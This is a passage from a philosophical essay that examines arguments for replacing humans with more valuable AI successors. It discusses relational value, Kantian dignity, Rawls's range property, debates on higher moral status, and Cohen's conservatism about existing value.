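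Chappell's version answers the charge that utilitarians see people as mere receptacles, but utilitarians who accept it can still favour replacement. A commenter on Chappell's *equal vs identical value* (2009) points out that people may be replaceable without being mere receptacles. Chappell's utilitarian would be sorry to lose the human but still count 4,000 as more than 400.

The article *separateness of persons* describes the standard version of a related objection, which concerns compensation. A greater benefit later can compensate a person for a harm she suffers now, but a benefit to someone else doesn't. If medicine extended a woman's life from 80 years to 800, she would enjoy the extra 3,600 units herself, but she would get none of them if a successor took her place.

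### Worth that depends on relations

The discussion so far has treated human worth as depending on what humans are like in themselves. Humans might instead have final value that depends on their history or their relations to other things.

Christine Korsgaard's *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983) argued that philosophers had confused two contrasts. One is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means, and the other is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from another source. On this view, a thing can be good as an end even though its value comes from another source. Korsgaard's example was a mink coat. People who want one won't accept a plastic parka instead, even if the parka is warmer, so they don't value the coat only as a means. But the coat's value still depends on something outside it, because nobody would have cared about coats if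 humans didn't feel the cold.

Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, suggested that a thing's value for its own sake may depend partly on its usefulness. His best-known case is Lincoln's pen. Its moment of usefulness is long past, but Kagan thought the world would be poorer without it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add a dress that people value because it belonged to Princess Diana. They argue that people who idolise Diana don't value the dress merely for its usefulness, for example as a way to feel connected to her. They compare it to an untouched wilderness, which we would go on valuing even if we could never visit it.

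A pen with a smoother nib than Lincoln's would write better, but it wouldn't have the history that makes Lincoln's pen precious. If human worth works the same way, a successor could surpass us in consciousness, reason and kindness and still lack that worth. The relation that matters might be our descent from earlier humans, our place in a shared history or, on some religious views, our relationship to God.

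In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker argues that objects like the pen and Diana's dress can't have final value, even on the accounts that Kagan and others give of it. The pen is valuable because it was useful in bringing about something good, so its value derives from the value of something else, and it isn't valuable for its own sake. The value of Diana's dress similarly depends on the value of her life, and would be different if she had been a villain. Tucker thinks that these objects have only sentimental value. The philosopher Bradford describes the opposing view, that extrinsic properties can ground final value, as dominant.

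If Tucker is right, any worth that humans get from the goodness of God or from our ancestors' achievements can't be final value. His argument is less convincing when the source of the value isn't good. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen mention a gun used at Verdun, and people may treasure such a gun without thinking the battle was good.

A practical worry is that value that depends on relations seems too easy to lose to support human rights. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley observed that a rare stamp can lose its value without changing, if the post office prints a few hundred million more. We would not want a person's right to life to depend on how many other people exist.

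Langton makes a similar case against Korsgaard's later view that human beings have value because we confer it on ourselves. Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who had studied Kant's philosophy, wrote to him in 1791 after an unhappy love affair. In a second letter, in 1793, she described a vast emptiness. Nothing mattered to her any longer, including herself, and in 1803 she killed herself. If people had value only because they valued themselves, Langton argues, von Herbert would have been right to think that she had none. Kant believed that no one can lose their dignity in this way, and Langton agrees.

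Self-conferred worth wouldn't keep successors out in any case, since an AI might value itself too.

Some relations can't be lost, however. Even if von Herbert no longer valued herself, she still had human parents. An inner feature can be lost, as when a head injury destroys someone's capacity to reason. For this reason, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguish intrinsic value from essential value, which a thing has in every possible situation in which it exists. People who want a secure basis for human rights seem to need essential value, and a relation might provide it as well as an inner feature.

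Basing rights on descent still gives the wrong result for the woman's atom-for-atom copy. The copy has no human parents, but it would feel torture just as keenly, and most people would say that it had the same right not to be tortured. Relations are a more convincing source of value for a marriage, a language or human civilisation as a whole. In those cases they support something like G. A. Cohen's case for keeping existing valuable things, but they don't explain a person's basic rights.

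### When neither is better

Step 5 also assumes that we can rank humans and successors on a single scale. The philosopher Peter Geach denied that anything is simply good, as opposed to good of its kind. A good singer is a person but need not be a good person, because "good" here means good as a singer. If Geach is right, we can ask whether something is a good human or a good AI, but not whether the AI is simply better than the human. Michael Zimmerman replies that intrinsic goodness is also a particular sort of goodness, a moral sort. In practice, we also compare things of different kinds without misunderstanding "good", as when a firefighter saves a child rather than a goldfish.

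Ruth Chang argues that two very different things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), she considers the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose neither was more creative than the other. If they were equal, a slightly more creative Mozart would have surpassed Michelangelo. That seems wrong, so they were not equal. Chang concludes that they were "on a par".

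She doesn't think this makes Mozart and Michelangelo incomparable. Mozart was clearly more creative than a talentless painter. We can imagine a series of painters from the talentless one to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. It is hard to see how one small improvement could make comparison with Mozart impossible.

Humans and successors could be on a par in the same way. A being that can't die, never panics and understands all of physics could never risk its life for a friend. Its existence might be neither better than ours, nor worse, nor equally good, and making the being slightly wiser might not change that.

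But parity requires each side to have some advantage. Hedden and Muñoz (2024), in *Dimensions of Value*, defend the principle that one thing is better overall if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all others. By this principle, a being just like a human, with the same mortality and friendships, but a little kinder, is better than the human, unless Regan is right that such differences don't affect a being's worth. Step 5 is only about what could exist, so one such possible being is enough to make it true. The clearest example of something better than us is therefore a slightly improved human. A more alien successor is more likely to be better in some respects and worse in others, which makes it harder to say that it is better overall.

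### Step 5 without intrinsic value

Denying that humans have intrinsic value doesn't avoid step 5, because step 5 follows from any standard that comes in degrees and on which humans don't have the highest possible score. For example, cheetahs run faster than we do and computers play better chess. Dan Faggella's potentia, the powers that help a thing to survive, is another such standard. So belief in the intrinsic value of human life is neither enough to establish step 5 nor necessary for it.

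Moore discussed one such standard, on which "better" means "better fitted to survive". He granted that this would make superiority objective, since it wouldn't depend on anyone's feelings. But the superiority wouldn't be intrinsic, because a type of being that flourishes in one environment may die out in another. An AI that runs in data centres might survive better than we do while the power stations keep working, but perish soon after they stop. By this standard it would go from better than us to worse, though its own nature hadn't changed.

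## Whether moral status can rise above the human level

To call a being worth more than a human can mean that it has a higher moral status, so that its interests would count for more than ours and killing it would be worse than killing one of us. Many philosophers believe that nothing could outrank people in this way, because the worth of a person doesn't come in amounts. If they are right, step 4 fails for the worth of a being.

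### Price and dignity

Kant gives the classic version of this view in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, where he contrasts price with dignity. An equivalent can replace anything that has a price. For example, a baker whose oven breaks can buy another that bakes just as well. Kant says that skill and hard work have a market price, and that wit and a lively imagination have an "affective price", but that nothing can replace keeping a promise or helping others on principle. He attributes dignity to whatever is above all price and so has no equivalent.

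Kant bases dignity on autonomy, the ability to act on moral laws that come from one's own reason. He ascribes dignity to every rational being, not only humans, so an artificial mind could have it too. Superior intelligence wouldn't give that mind more dignity than we have, because Kant counts cleverness among the talents that can be replaced by something of equal value.

The contrast also bears on replacement. A successor with dignity of its own would not make up for the people it replaced, just as parents who lose a son and later have a daughter haven't got their son back, however gifted she is.

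Kant places dignity "infinitely far above all price", but he adds that we can't calculate with it or compare it with a price. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, therefore prefers to speak of the status of humanity rather than its value. On his reading, humanity makes someone a member of the group over which our principles of action must be universalisable, which means roughly that everyone in the group could act on them. Membership doesn't come in degrees, just as someone who votes more wisely than her neighbour is no more a voter than he is.

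Kant allows for a being above us. In his ideal community, the realm of ends, ordinary members obey moral laws that they give themselves. It may also have a supreme head, who has no needs, has unlimited powers and is subject to nobody else's will. The members are still ends in themselves, and nothing in Kant's account suggests that they matter less because the head exists.

### Points inside a circle

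The ability to reason about morality seems to vary from person to person, so it is not clear how it could give everyone the same worth, as Kant held.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, answers with what he calls a range property, which depends on something that varies but belongs equally to everything that has it. Being inside a circle is an example. If a circle has radius 1 and its center is at the origin, a point (*x*, *y*) lies inside it when *x*² + *y*² is less than 1. The point (0.9, 0) is much closer to the edge than (0, 0), but both are equally inside the circle.

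Rawls thinks the basis of human equality works the same way. We owe equal justice to anyone who has at least a minimal capacity to form a conception of their own good and to develop a sense of justice. Someone with exceptional skill in applying principles of justice may make a better judge and deserve the benefits of that office, but doesn't have greater basic rights.

By this standard, any AI that met the minimum would be our equal, even if it far exceeded that minimum. Its builders would owe it what they owe one another. But it could not demand that humans make way for it, just as a brilliant judge could not demand that slower colleagues make way for her.

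Rawls suspects that people who find this implausible are assuming that morality tells us to maximise something. If the goal is the greatest total satisfaction, it may make sense to give more rights to those who produce or enjoy more of it. His own theory has no such goal. He admits, however, that in his account of equality "none of this is literally argument".

Andersson (2022) reports in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality* that critics quickly dismiss Rawls's range property because he gives no good reason to ignore differences above the minimum. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that if a capacity confers status because it is so valuable, more of it should be more valuable still. Points in a circle don't raise this problem, because nobody thinks being inside makes a point more valuable.

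Andersson defends Rawls by arguing that Rawls was asking only how people who cooperate should share the benefits and burdens, and that the minimum capacities are enough to take part in cooperation. Andersson adds that how far a person exceeds the minimum depends on arbitrary factors, which shouldn't affect anyone's status.

The point about cooperation is plausible, but it covers only part of morality. It implies that a successor who worked alongside us would be an equal partner, but leaves open whether killing the successor would be worse than killing a human. The appeal to arbitrary factors applies more broadly, but it may also rule out giving lower status to creatures below the minimum, since they too are there through bad luck. No chimpanzee chose to be born a chimpanzee.

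Some religious believers avoid the problem by not basing human worth on capacities. A reader commenting on Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026) points to the *imago dei*, the belief that God made humans in his image. On this view, dignity comes from an act of creation, and all humans receive it equally. "One cannot grade what is given", the reader writes, adding that Ubuntu, Buddhism and Daoism also resist ranking beings by their abilities.

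But gifts can be unequal, as when a king makes one subject a duke and another a knight. Human equality therefore rests on the further belief that God gave every human the same dignity, which leaves open what God might give to other beings. Psalm 8 in the King James translation even describes man as "a little lower than the angels", though believers have not usually concluded that angels should replace humans.

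### Beings above persons

Philosophers have examined the possibility of higher moral status most closely in a debate about human enhancement. Much of it responds to Allen Buchanan's *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). Buchanan defends what he calls the moral equality assumption, that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. In his view, someone whose practical reasoning was greatly improved by a genetic change would be an enhanced person, not a higher kind of being. People already differ widely in how well they reason, and we don't give them different moral status because of it. Buchanan admits that we may lack the imagination to conceive of a higher status, but he will remain unconvinced until someone describes what would qualify a being for it.

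One reason to think that nothing could outrank persons is that they are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the greater benefit of others. If this protection were absolute, no being could have more of it. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, replies that hardly anyone believes it is absolute. Most people would accept killing one innocent person if that were the only way to save a large enough number of others from murder. Inviolability therefore comes in degrees, and some being could have more of it than we do.

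McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose minds surpass ours by more than ours surpass those of the cleverest animals. They also live longer and are capable of much greater well-being. Suppose that we may kill one innocent ordinary person only if doing so saves about 1,000 others. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 supra-persons, or 900, would also be enough. To justify killing one supra-person, we might have to save 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000. On these illustrative figures, a supra-person counts for between about 1.05 and 2 ordinary people, a far smaller difference than most people see between a human and a sheep.

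McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of our existing capacities wouldn't be enough for a higher moral status. But improving several capacities together might produce a new one, just as self-consciousness seems to have emerged from simpler abilities in our animal ancestors. For example, supra-persons might be able to experience another individual's mental states from the inside while also reflecting on them from their own point of view. This would help them act morally more than empathy would.

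His other example is libertarian free will, the power to make choices that prior causes don't determine. Many people have said that this power sets us above animals. If supra-persons had it and we didn't, they would have what we thought made us special. But if this power were what raised a being above animals, we who lack it would never have been above them. Anyone who is sure that we are above animals must think our status rests on something else.

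In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) argues that a moral status above ours is probable, not just conceivable. He distinguishes strong thresholds, beyond which no improvement raises status, from weak ones, beyond which moderate improvements don't raise it but larger ones might. A Spanish school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary in ability, but a large enough improvement moves a student up. If personhood is a weak threshold, all humans can have equal moral status and something else can still have a higher one.

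Agar appeals to the moral statuses we already recognise to argue that there is a higher one. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning has no upper limit, so it would be surprising if there were no status above ours.

This is weak evidence, since it consists of only two steps upwards, and a series of thresholds can end. In England, children become criminally responsible at ten and adults at eighteen, but there is no later age at which they become something more than adults. The series ends there because an adult can do everything that the law's distinction is about. Whether there is a status above personhood likewise depends on why personhood matters, not on how many steps lie below it.

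Agar also explains why nobody can meet Buchanan's demand for a description of a higher moral status. If the status depends on a form of reasoning, we could fully understand that reasoning only if we could do it ourselves, and then we would already have the status. Similarly, you don't really understand a mathematical proof unless you could work through its key steps. The argument is ingenious, but it also means that our failure to describe a higher status could never count against its existence.

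He proposes that we defer to much cleverer beings, as a weak mathematics student defers to a strong one, if they are sincere. But sincere beings can still be biased. McMahan thinks the belief that nobody could rank above us is "too congenial to be true", and enhanced beings would have the same reason to distrust the belief that they ranked above everyone else.

### One threshold or several

Both sides face a dilemma. Let *g* again be the amount of the valuable feature, and let *S*(*g*) be the moral status of a being with that amount. If *S* rises with every increase in *g*, a successor with more of the feature than we have has higher moral status than we do, but the more thoughtful of two sisters also has higher status than the other. If *S* instead jumps at a threshold between animals and persons and stays constant above it, the sisters have equal status. But then we need a reason why *S*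 doesn't jump again somewhere above the human range.

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that moral status rises with capacities. He reasons that the features underlying moral standing come in degrees, so beings with more of them should count for more unless something prevents it. He accepts that there could be "superior beings" with a higher status than ours, and finds the thought humbling but not unacceptable. Inequality among ordinary adults worries him more. Jeff Sebo, in a review of the book, observes that questions about degrees of status are sensitive because they may apply within our own species.

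Kagan tries to avoid that inequality by asking which moral rules would work best for agents like us, who are bad at measuring one another's minds. We would make too many mistakes with a hundred levels of status, so the best rules probably contain about half a dozen. Normal adult humans would all share one level, while dogs might be on another and fish on a third. Extraordinary individuals could be exceptions. Kagan imagines a golden retriever that takes a supervitamin, discusses its summer plans and writes poetry, and he thinks it should have the same status as a person. If we met superior beings, we might have to add a few levels for them.

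This secures equality among humans, but only because our judgement is limited. Kagan concedes that agents with better judgement might have more levels of status. A superintelligence that could measure human minds accurately might have rules that put the two sisters at different levels. People who think they have equal worth usually mean an equality that doesn't depend on how well anyone can measure their minds.

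One way out of the dilemma is to hold that *S* is the same for every being that can feel. Kagan calls this view unitarianism and rejects it, but *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), a review essay on his book, concludes that moral status may not be hierarchical. On the unitarian view, no successor could have higher moral status than humans, but humans wouldn't have higher status than mice either.

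Someone who believes that humans have higher moral status than mice, but not lower moral status than any successor, has to explain why personhood is the last threshold. David DeGrazia argues that enhanced beings would be as justified in placing themselves above us as we are in placing ourselves above animals. But according to *Persons, post-persons and thresholds* (2012), his argument gives us no reason to doubt that all persons are equal.

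One explanation draws on an idea Buchanan discusses, that persons can hold one another to account. A sheep can't ask a farmer to justify himself. A patient may be unable to follow the statistics behind her surgeon's advice, but she can ask why he wants to operate, object to his answer and refuse. She could do the same with a far cleverer surgeon. To justify a second threshold, we would need a comparable practice that successors could take part in and humans could not.

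Accountability has degrees too. We can hold a four-year-old accountable for hitting her brother but not for signing a contract. Beings who hardly ever reasoned badly or broke their word might see us as we see four-year-olds. But we don't think four-year-olds matter less than adults, and we make decisions for them for their own sake. So even if successors were right to see us as children, that would be a reason to give them authority over us, not to rank our lives below theirs.

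A harder problem for this explanation is that some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to hold anyone to account. Rawls leaves room for them by treating his minimum as sufficient for equal justice without deciding whether it is necessary. McMahan notes that most people regard the severely disabled as no less inviolable than anyone else, even though some animals have greater mental abilities. If most people are right, a vast difference in mental capacity need not affect status, and the same could be true of the difference between successors and us. But status would then have to depend on something other than capacity, and McMahan thinks nobody has found a satisfactory alternative that still ranks humans above animals.

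### Three routes to superhuman standing

The philosopher Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might come to have a higher moral status than ours.

The simplest way a being might have higher moral status than humans is by having much more of something that already matters, such as the capacity to feel pleasure, to reason about its duties, or to flourish in friendship, work and play. Schwitzgebel doubts that this is enough. Some people feel great joys and sorrows every day while others stay calm, and we don't think the more emotional people deserve more consideration. Nor do we give extra weight to people who are more rational or more creative. Like Rawls, he finds it plausible that only reaching a threshold of these capacities matters, so exceeding it doesn't raise moral status.

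He sees two ways to answer this doubt. The being might have so much more of the feature that the difference became one of kind. Or it might have the same formal status as we do but deserve more weight in practice, just as many utilitarians count the pains of mice and humans equally but still give priority to humans because their experiences are richer. The first answer still requires the second threshold. Under the other, the being has more at stake than we do but no higher status.

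A being might instead have some capacity that we can't conceive of. A sea turtle matters morally because it can feel pain, but perhaps it matters less than a human because it can't follow ethical norms, a capacity it could never understand. Some further capacity might likewise separate us from beings with higher moral status. Schwitzgebel notes that you can resist this argument if you think moral standing depends on only one thing, such as pleasure. People who think it depends on several things have no clear reason to believe that humans have them all.

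Some capacity we can't conceive of might confer a higher moral status than ours, but this possibility is of little use to a successionist. We couldn't tell which machines had the capacity or build one that did. An AI might tell us it had the capacity, but we couldn't distinguish a superior being from a mistaken or dishonest one.

Schwitzgebel finds "one person, one point" attractive, but thinks the principle might break down because we can't count the persons. An AI might split into a hundred copies and later merge some of them. Suppose it splits just before a ship sinks, then claims a hundred places in the lifeboats. Giving it only one place seems wrong if each copy is afraid to die, but giving it a hundred seems wrong if the copies were going to merge by evening. Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no definite answer, and that for some purposes such a being might deserve more consideration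 than one human.

He calls this a partly superhuman standing. It differs from the kind McMahan and Agar have in mind, because having many claims is not the same as having a higher rank. A family of ten takes up more seats in a lifeboat than a hermit, but no member of the family matters more than the hermit.

### What higher status would permit

Agar uses a burning building to explain differences in moral status. It would be a mistake to rescue a rock instead of a cat, or a cat instead of a person. If our successors have a higher moral status than we do, a firefighter who can carry out only one victim should presumably choose the successor over the human.

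Choosing to save a successor over a human wouldn't prove that the successor had a higher status. Douglas (2012) explains in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* that on DeGrazia's preferred model, all sentient beings have the same status, but some have more or stronger interests. We can therefore save a human before a dog without giving the human a higher status. A successor with seven centuries left to live might lose more by dying than a sixty-year-old man would, just as a child might.

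Being entitled to rescue first does not by itself permit killing others to save you. The firefighter may leave the human behind but may not start the fire, or throw the human into it to clear a path. On McMahan's figures, killing one ordinary person would be justified only if it saved about 900 supra-persons, who would have to exist already and be in danger, so building new successors would not count as a rescue. A lower status also would not oblige us to give in. Another reader of Schwitzgebel's essay argues that if aliens threatened humanity, we ought to resist them by every possible means.

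Agar fears that the difference in status would matter far more often than in emergencies. Humans sacrifice animals for mere benefits, as when researchers infect monkeys to study human diseases. We don't allow experiments like these on unwilling people, but Agar suggests that this may be only because nobody has a higher status than they do. If post-persons existed, they might be morally entitled to experiment on us, and we would be the obvious subjects because we resemble them. In that case the post-persons would be acting rightly, so we would have no complaint against them, but we could complain about whoever had created them. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating them.

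Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, agrees that higher status may be possible but rejects Agar's conclusion. Agar assumes that post-persons would always treat us as morality requires, yet he bases his prediction of how we would fare on monkeys, which humans often mistreat. Douglas argues that we should compare ourselves with monkeys in a world where humans treated them only in justified ways, and that those monkeys might be no worse off because humans exist.

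Douglas also thinks that the lives of post-persons could be good enough to outweigh harm to us. He imagines a world that contains every sentient animal except persons, and a godlike observer who must decide whether to add persons. Their arrival would make life worse for the other animals, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas doubts that adding them would clearly be wrong. His argument needs something like step 6, the premise that we have reason to bring about what is more valuable. That premise doesn't follow from higher status alone, because a being that doesn't exist has no status, and nobody wrongs it by failing to create it.

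Even if Douglas is right, the persons in his example join the animals rather than replace them. Most people believe that humans have a higher status than dogs, but few would accept exterminating dogs so that their food could support more humans. Kagan, who argues that animals count for less than people, calls our present treatment of them "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

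## The value of what already exists

Many people would accept that something better than humans is possible and still see no reason to replace humans with it, just as parents can admit that the boy next door is cleverer and kinder than their own son without wanting to swap. The philosopher G. A. Cohen turned this attitude into a general principle about value shortly before he died in 2009.

Cohen was a socialist who firmly opposed the British Conservative Party. He worked out his case for conservatism in response to a proposal that his Oxford college, All Souls, take outside money, as Michael Otsuka (2012) recounts in the *Editor's Preface* to Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*.

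### Cohen's conservatism

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could take its place. He opposes the view that valuable things matter only for the value they carry, because on that view we should destroy a good thing whenever doing so gets us a better one.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the idea with a statue. Suppose Michelangelo carved his David from a unique material and then realised that he could destroy it and use the material to carve an even more beautiful Eve. On Cohen's view, he should leave David alone, even though Eve would be better. David has particular value, which means that it deserves to survive as the particular valuable thing it is.

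A thing has personal value because of its relation to someone. A bride may keep her wedding dress even though shops sell finer ones, and a family may keep an arthritic dog even if a friend offers a livelier puppy.

Cohen thought humans have both kinds of value. We have reason to preserve human beings because they are valuable creatures, and a further reason because "they are us". He didn't want genetic engineers to remove all our faults, even envy, since he suspected that some belong to the package that makes humans the creatures we cherish. The further reason is a preference for one's own kind, which a successor wouldn't share, but anyone can recognise particular value. If Cohen is right, even an AI with no fondness for humans would have some reason to keep them.

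Cohen's principle is compatible with steps 1 to 5 of the argument for replacement, and even with step 6, the premise that we have reason to bring about what is more valuable. But if we also have reason to keep what exists, step 8 no longer follows, because the reason to keep humans might be stronger.

It might also be the weaker one, as Cohen conceded. Let *v* be the value of the existing thing, *w* the value of its replacement and *c* the strength of the reason to keep what exists. Someone who cares only about total value will swap whenever *w* > *v*, but Cohen's conservative will swap only when *w* > *v* + *c*. If *v* is 100 and *c* is 20, the conservative turns down a replacement worth 110 but accepts one worth 150, while regretting what is lost. Cohen also held that justice always outweighs the conservative bias. He never said how large *c* is, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*,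 a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes him asking readers not to expect an answer.

This is a serious limitation, because successionists rarely promise something only slightly better than us. Swapping a human for the successor who lives for 800 years would gain 3,600 units of welfare, so *c* would have to be at least that large to rule it out. A conservative could reply that *c* is enormous for people, since hardly anyone would kill a contented man to make room for someone with ten times his welfare. But his right not to be killed can explain that judgement without Cohen's principle. If humanity dwindled peacefully and nobody's rights were violated, the objection to replacing us would rest on Cohen's principle alone, and it is much less clear that *c* is large enough in that case.

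### Whether history explains the examples

The reason to preserve David may lie in its past. Pugh and colleagues change the story so that Michelangelo has enough material to carve Eve without touching David. As soon as he finishes Eve, he thinks of a still better statue, which he could make only by destroying it. Replacing Eve seems much easier to accept than replacing David. Both statues exist, but Eve lacks David's centuries of admirers. Pugh and colleagues conclude that a shared history gives us stronger reasons to keep a thing than its mere existence does.

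Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialists can count historical significance as a source of final value, as some philosophers do with Lincoln's pen. If those philosophers are right, a consequentialist could also keep David, because destroying it would lose more value than Eve would add. O'Brien argues in *Conservatism Reconsidered* that our judgements about Cohen's examples don't favour Cohen's principle over ordinary theories of value, though O'Brien thinks a differently constructed case does.

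Humanity has a very long history, so it would do well on this account too. But history would then be one more item in the total, and successors would acquire their own over the centuries.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we have reason to keep the valuable things in our lives because we become attached to them and it hurts to lose them. This explains the cases of the bride and the family with the old dog very well. It protects humanity less, because attachments can fade. If the last humans came to love their AI companions more than the human race, they could let humanity end without much pain.

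### The reversal test

Critics suspect that conservatism is just status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever happens to be the case. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe an experiment in which researchers gave each student either a decorated mug or a large Swiss chocolate bar at random, then let them exchange it for the other. About half the students should have preferred the other gift, but roughly 90 per cent kept the one they had.

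Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect this bias in ethics. They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even by a safe and cheap method, whether it would be good to lower it. Someone who says no, as almost everyone does, must think our present intelligence is at a local optimum, a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a scale are like that, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were at one, so a person who opposes both changes needs to explain why we are.

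One possible explanation is that evolution gave us the best level of intelligence, as it probably gave us hearts of the right size. Bostrom and Ord reply that evolution selects for having descendants, not for living well, and that it was subject to limits that no longer apply. For example, a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal, but doctors can now perform caesareans. Another explanation is that the change itself would take effort, since schools would have to rewrite their curricula. Bostrom and Ord think this effort would be small compared with a permanent benefit.

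They also offer a second test that takes such costs into account. Imagine that a poison enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than people are today. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. If it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it seems good to raise it in ours as well.

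The tests make a good case for improving people but have little bearing on replacing them. Everyone in the poisoned town survives and becomes cleverer, so no one is replaced. Bostrom and Ord designed the test for quantities that vary continuously, and they note that its results are less definite for very large changes. Replacing humans with other beings also isn't a change along a scale. A mother would refuse to swap her daughter for a cleverer girl or a duller one. She would refuse because she objects to the swap itself, not because she believes her daughter has the best possible level of intelligence.

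Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, makes a similar defence of conservatism. He agrees that we have no reason to prefer something merely because it exists. But if Cohen is right, we have a reason to preserve valuable things that applies only to things that already exist, so a preference for the status quo can be a response to a good reason. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's children and wealth, and later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as before. Nebel thinks Job still has reason to wish that his first children had lived. He calls the argument only a partial rescue for opponents of enhancement, because the benefits of greater intelligence might outweigh the reason to stay as we are.

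Conservatism has the odd consequence that our preference between humans and their successors would depend on which of them existed. If the successors had come first and someone proposed replacing them with humans, we would have the same kind of reason to keep the successors. Nebel answers that such preferences aren't inconsistent, because nobody holds both at once. A couple who had adopted a different baby would have loved that one, and they would not have traded him for the child they have now. But for the same reason, conservatism supports keeping humans only while they exist, and would support keeping the successors once they had replaced us.

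Another worry is that we love the human condition only because we cannot escape it. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people living under oppression can come to accept it, and a successionist could say the same about humans who praise death and frailty. Nebel replies that it is irrational to prefer something bad, however used to it we are. Conservatism gives us a reason to keep friendship but not dementia. Its implications for envy, which Cohen was inclined to keep, are less clear.

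In a later paper, *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), Nebel favours what he calls object-affecting conservatism. Roughly, destroying a valuable thing is bad for that thing, while a replacement that never comes into existence loses nothing. On this view, existing people would lose something if we replaced them, but successors we never built would not.

### Keeping humanity going

Cohen's principle applies most clearly to people who are alive now. Pugh and colleagues point out that future humans don't exist yet, so it is hard to see what reason we could have to conserve them. They think the principle even favours lengthening the lives of existing people over creating new generations. If humanity ended because everyone freely chose to have no children, no existing person would be lost. A conservative who objects to that ending has to regard humanity itself as an existing thing, like a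 college that survives while its members come and go.

In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Johann Frick contrasts two reasons for preventing extinction. One is that there should be as many happy lives as possible. Many people doubt this, because they don't think a couple has a moral reason to have a child just because the child would be happy. The other reason, which Frick prefers, is that humanity has final value (value for its own sake). Humans can reason, respond to morality, make art and discover how the world works, and Frick argues that the fitting response to a species with these capacities is to sustain it.

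Sustaining a valuable thing is different from producing more of it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon observed that a man who betrays one friend in order to make several new ones doesn't show how much he values friendship. In the same way, Frick's view gives us a reason to keep humanity going but no reason to fill the universe with valuable beings. It therefore undercuts step 6 if that step means that the more valuable beings there are, the better. It also doesn't require humanity to be large, since a billion people could keep the species going as well as ten billion.

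A successionist could answer that an artificial civilisation might also reason, make art and do science, perhaps better than we do, and so could replace us if those capacities are what make humanity valuable. But creating a second valuable thing doesn't preserve the first. When the last speaker of a language dies, a linguist can't save it by inventing a richer one. To give this reply, though, Frick needs something like Cohen's idea that a valuable thing matters as the particular thing it is. Humanity's capacities explain why it is valuable, but not why a more capable civilisation wouldn't be an adequate substitute.

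### Those who live after us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason for humanity to continue that concerns people alive today. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks you to imagine that you will live a long, normal life, but that everyone on Earth will die in a disaster thirty days after your death. Most people would find this devastating, although it wouldn't shorten their lives. A researcher looking for a cure that may take a century to find would probably lose motivation.

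You might be upset only because your children and friends would die in the disaster. So Scheffler also considers a world like the one in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but there will never be another generation. He expects people would still despair. He concludes that much of what we value depends on others living after us, and that in some ways the existence of these strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

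We can't be sure how people would react, and their despair might be a mistake. A nurse who eases a patient's pain does some good even if humanity has no future. The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that Scheffler's view makes life resemble a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation depends on the next and the last is left with nothing. But Scheffler claims only that part of what we value depends on later generations. The last generation would still have music and friendship, even if it had little reason to start building a cathedral.

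If Scheffler is right, even a peaceful end to humanity would harm the people who knew it was coming. But his argument may not require our successors to be human.

Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such offspring might continue what we value for longer than our biological descendants could, which gives us some reason to create them. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who builds himself a daughter. Artificial offspring would think much as we do and care about similar things, but they would be free of most of our physical weaknesses. They could make voyages between the stars that would kill a human crew, and they could pursue science without getting tired. Danaher allows that other considerations might outweigh this reason to create them, and he doesn't propose that people stop having children.

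Danaher infers from Scheffler's infertility case that we want future people to live lives like ours, whether or not they are human. People who never planned to have children would despair in that case too, so our own genes can't be what matters. But the inference is too quick, because a childless woman may not care whether her own family continues and still care very much whether human beings do.

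Danaher also repeats the disaster story with a next generation that consists entirely of beings like Data. He expects that their destruction would distress us as much as the destruction of humans. Perhaps it would, but that shows only that they would be worth mourning. To find out whether they could take our place, we should imagine the infertile world and ask how much less people would despair if they learned that androids would carry on. A physicist might feel much better because androids could finish her work, while a midwife might not.

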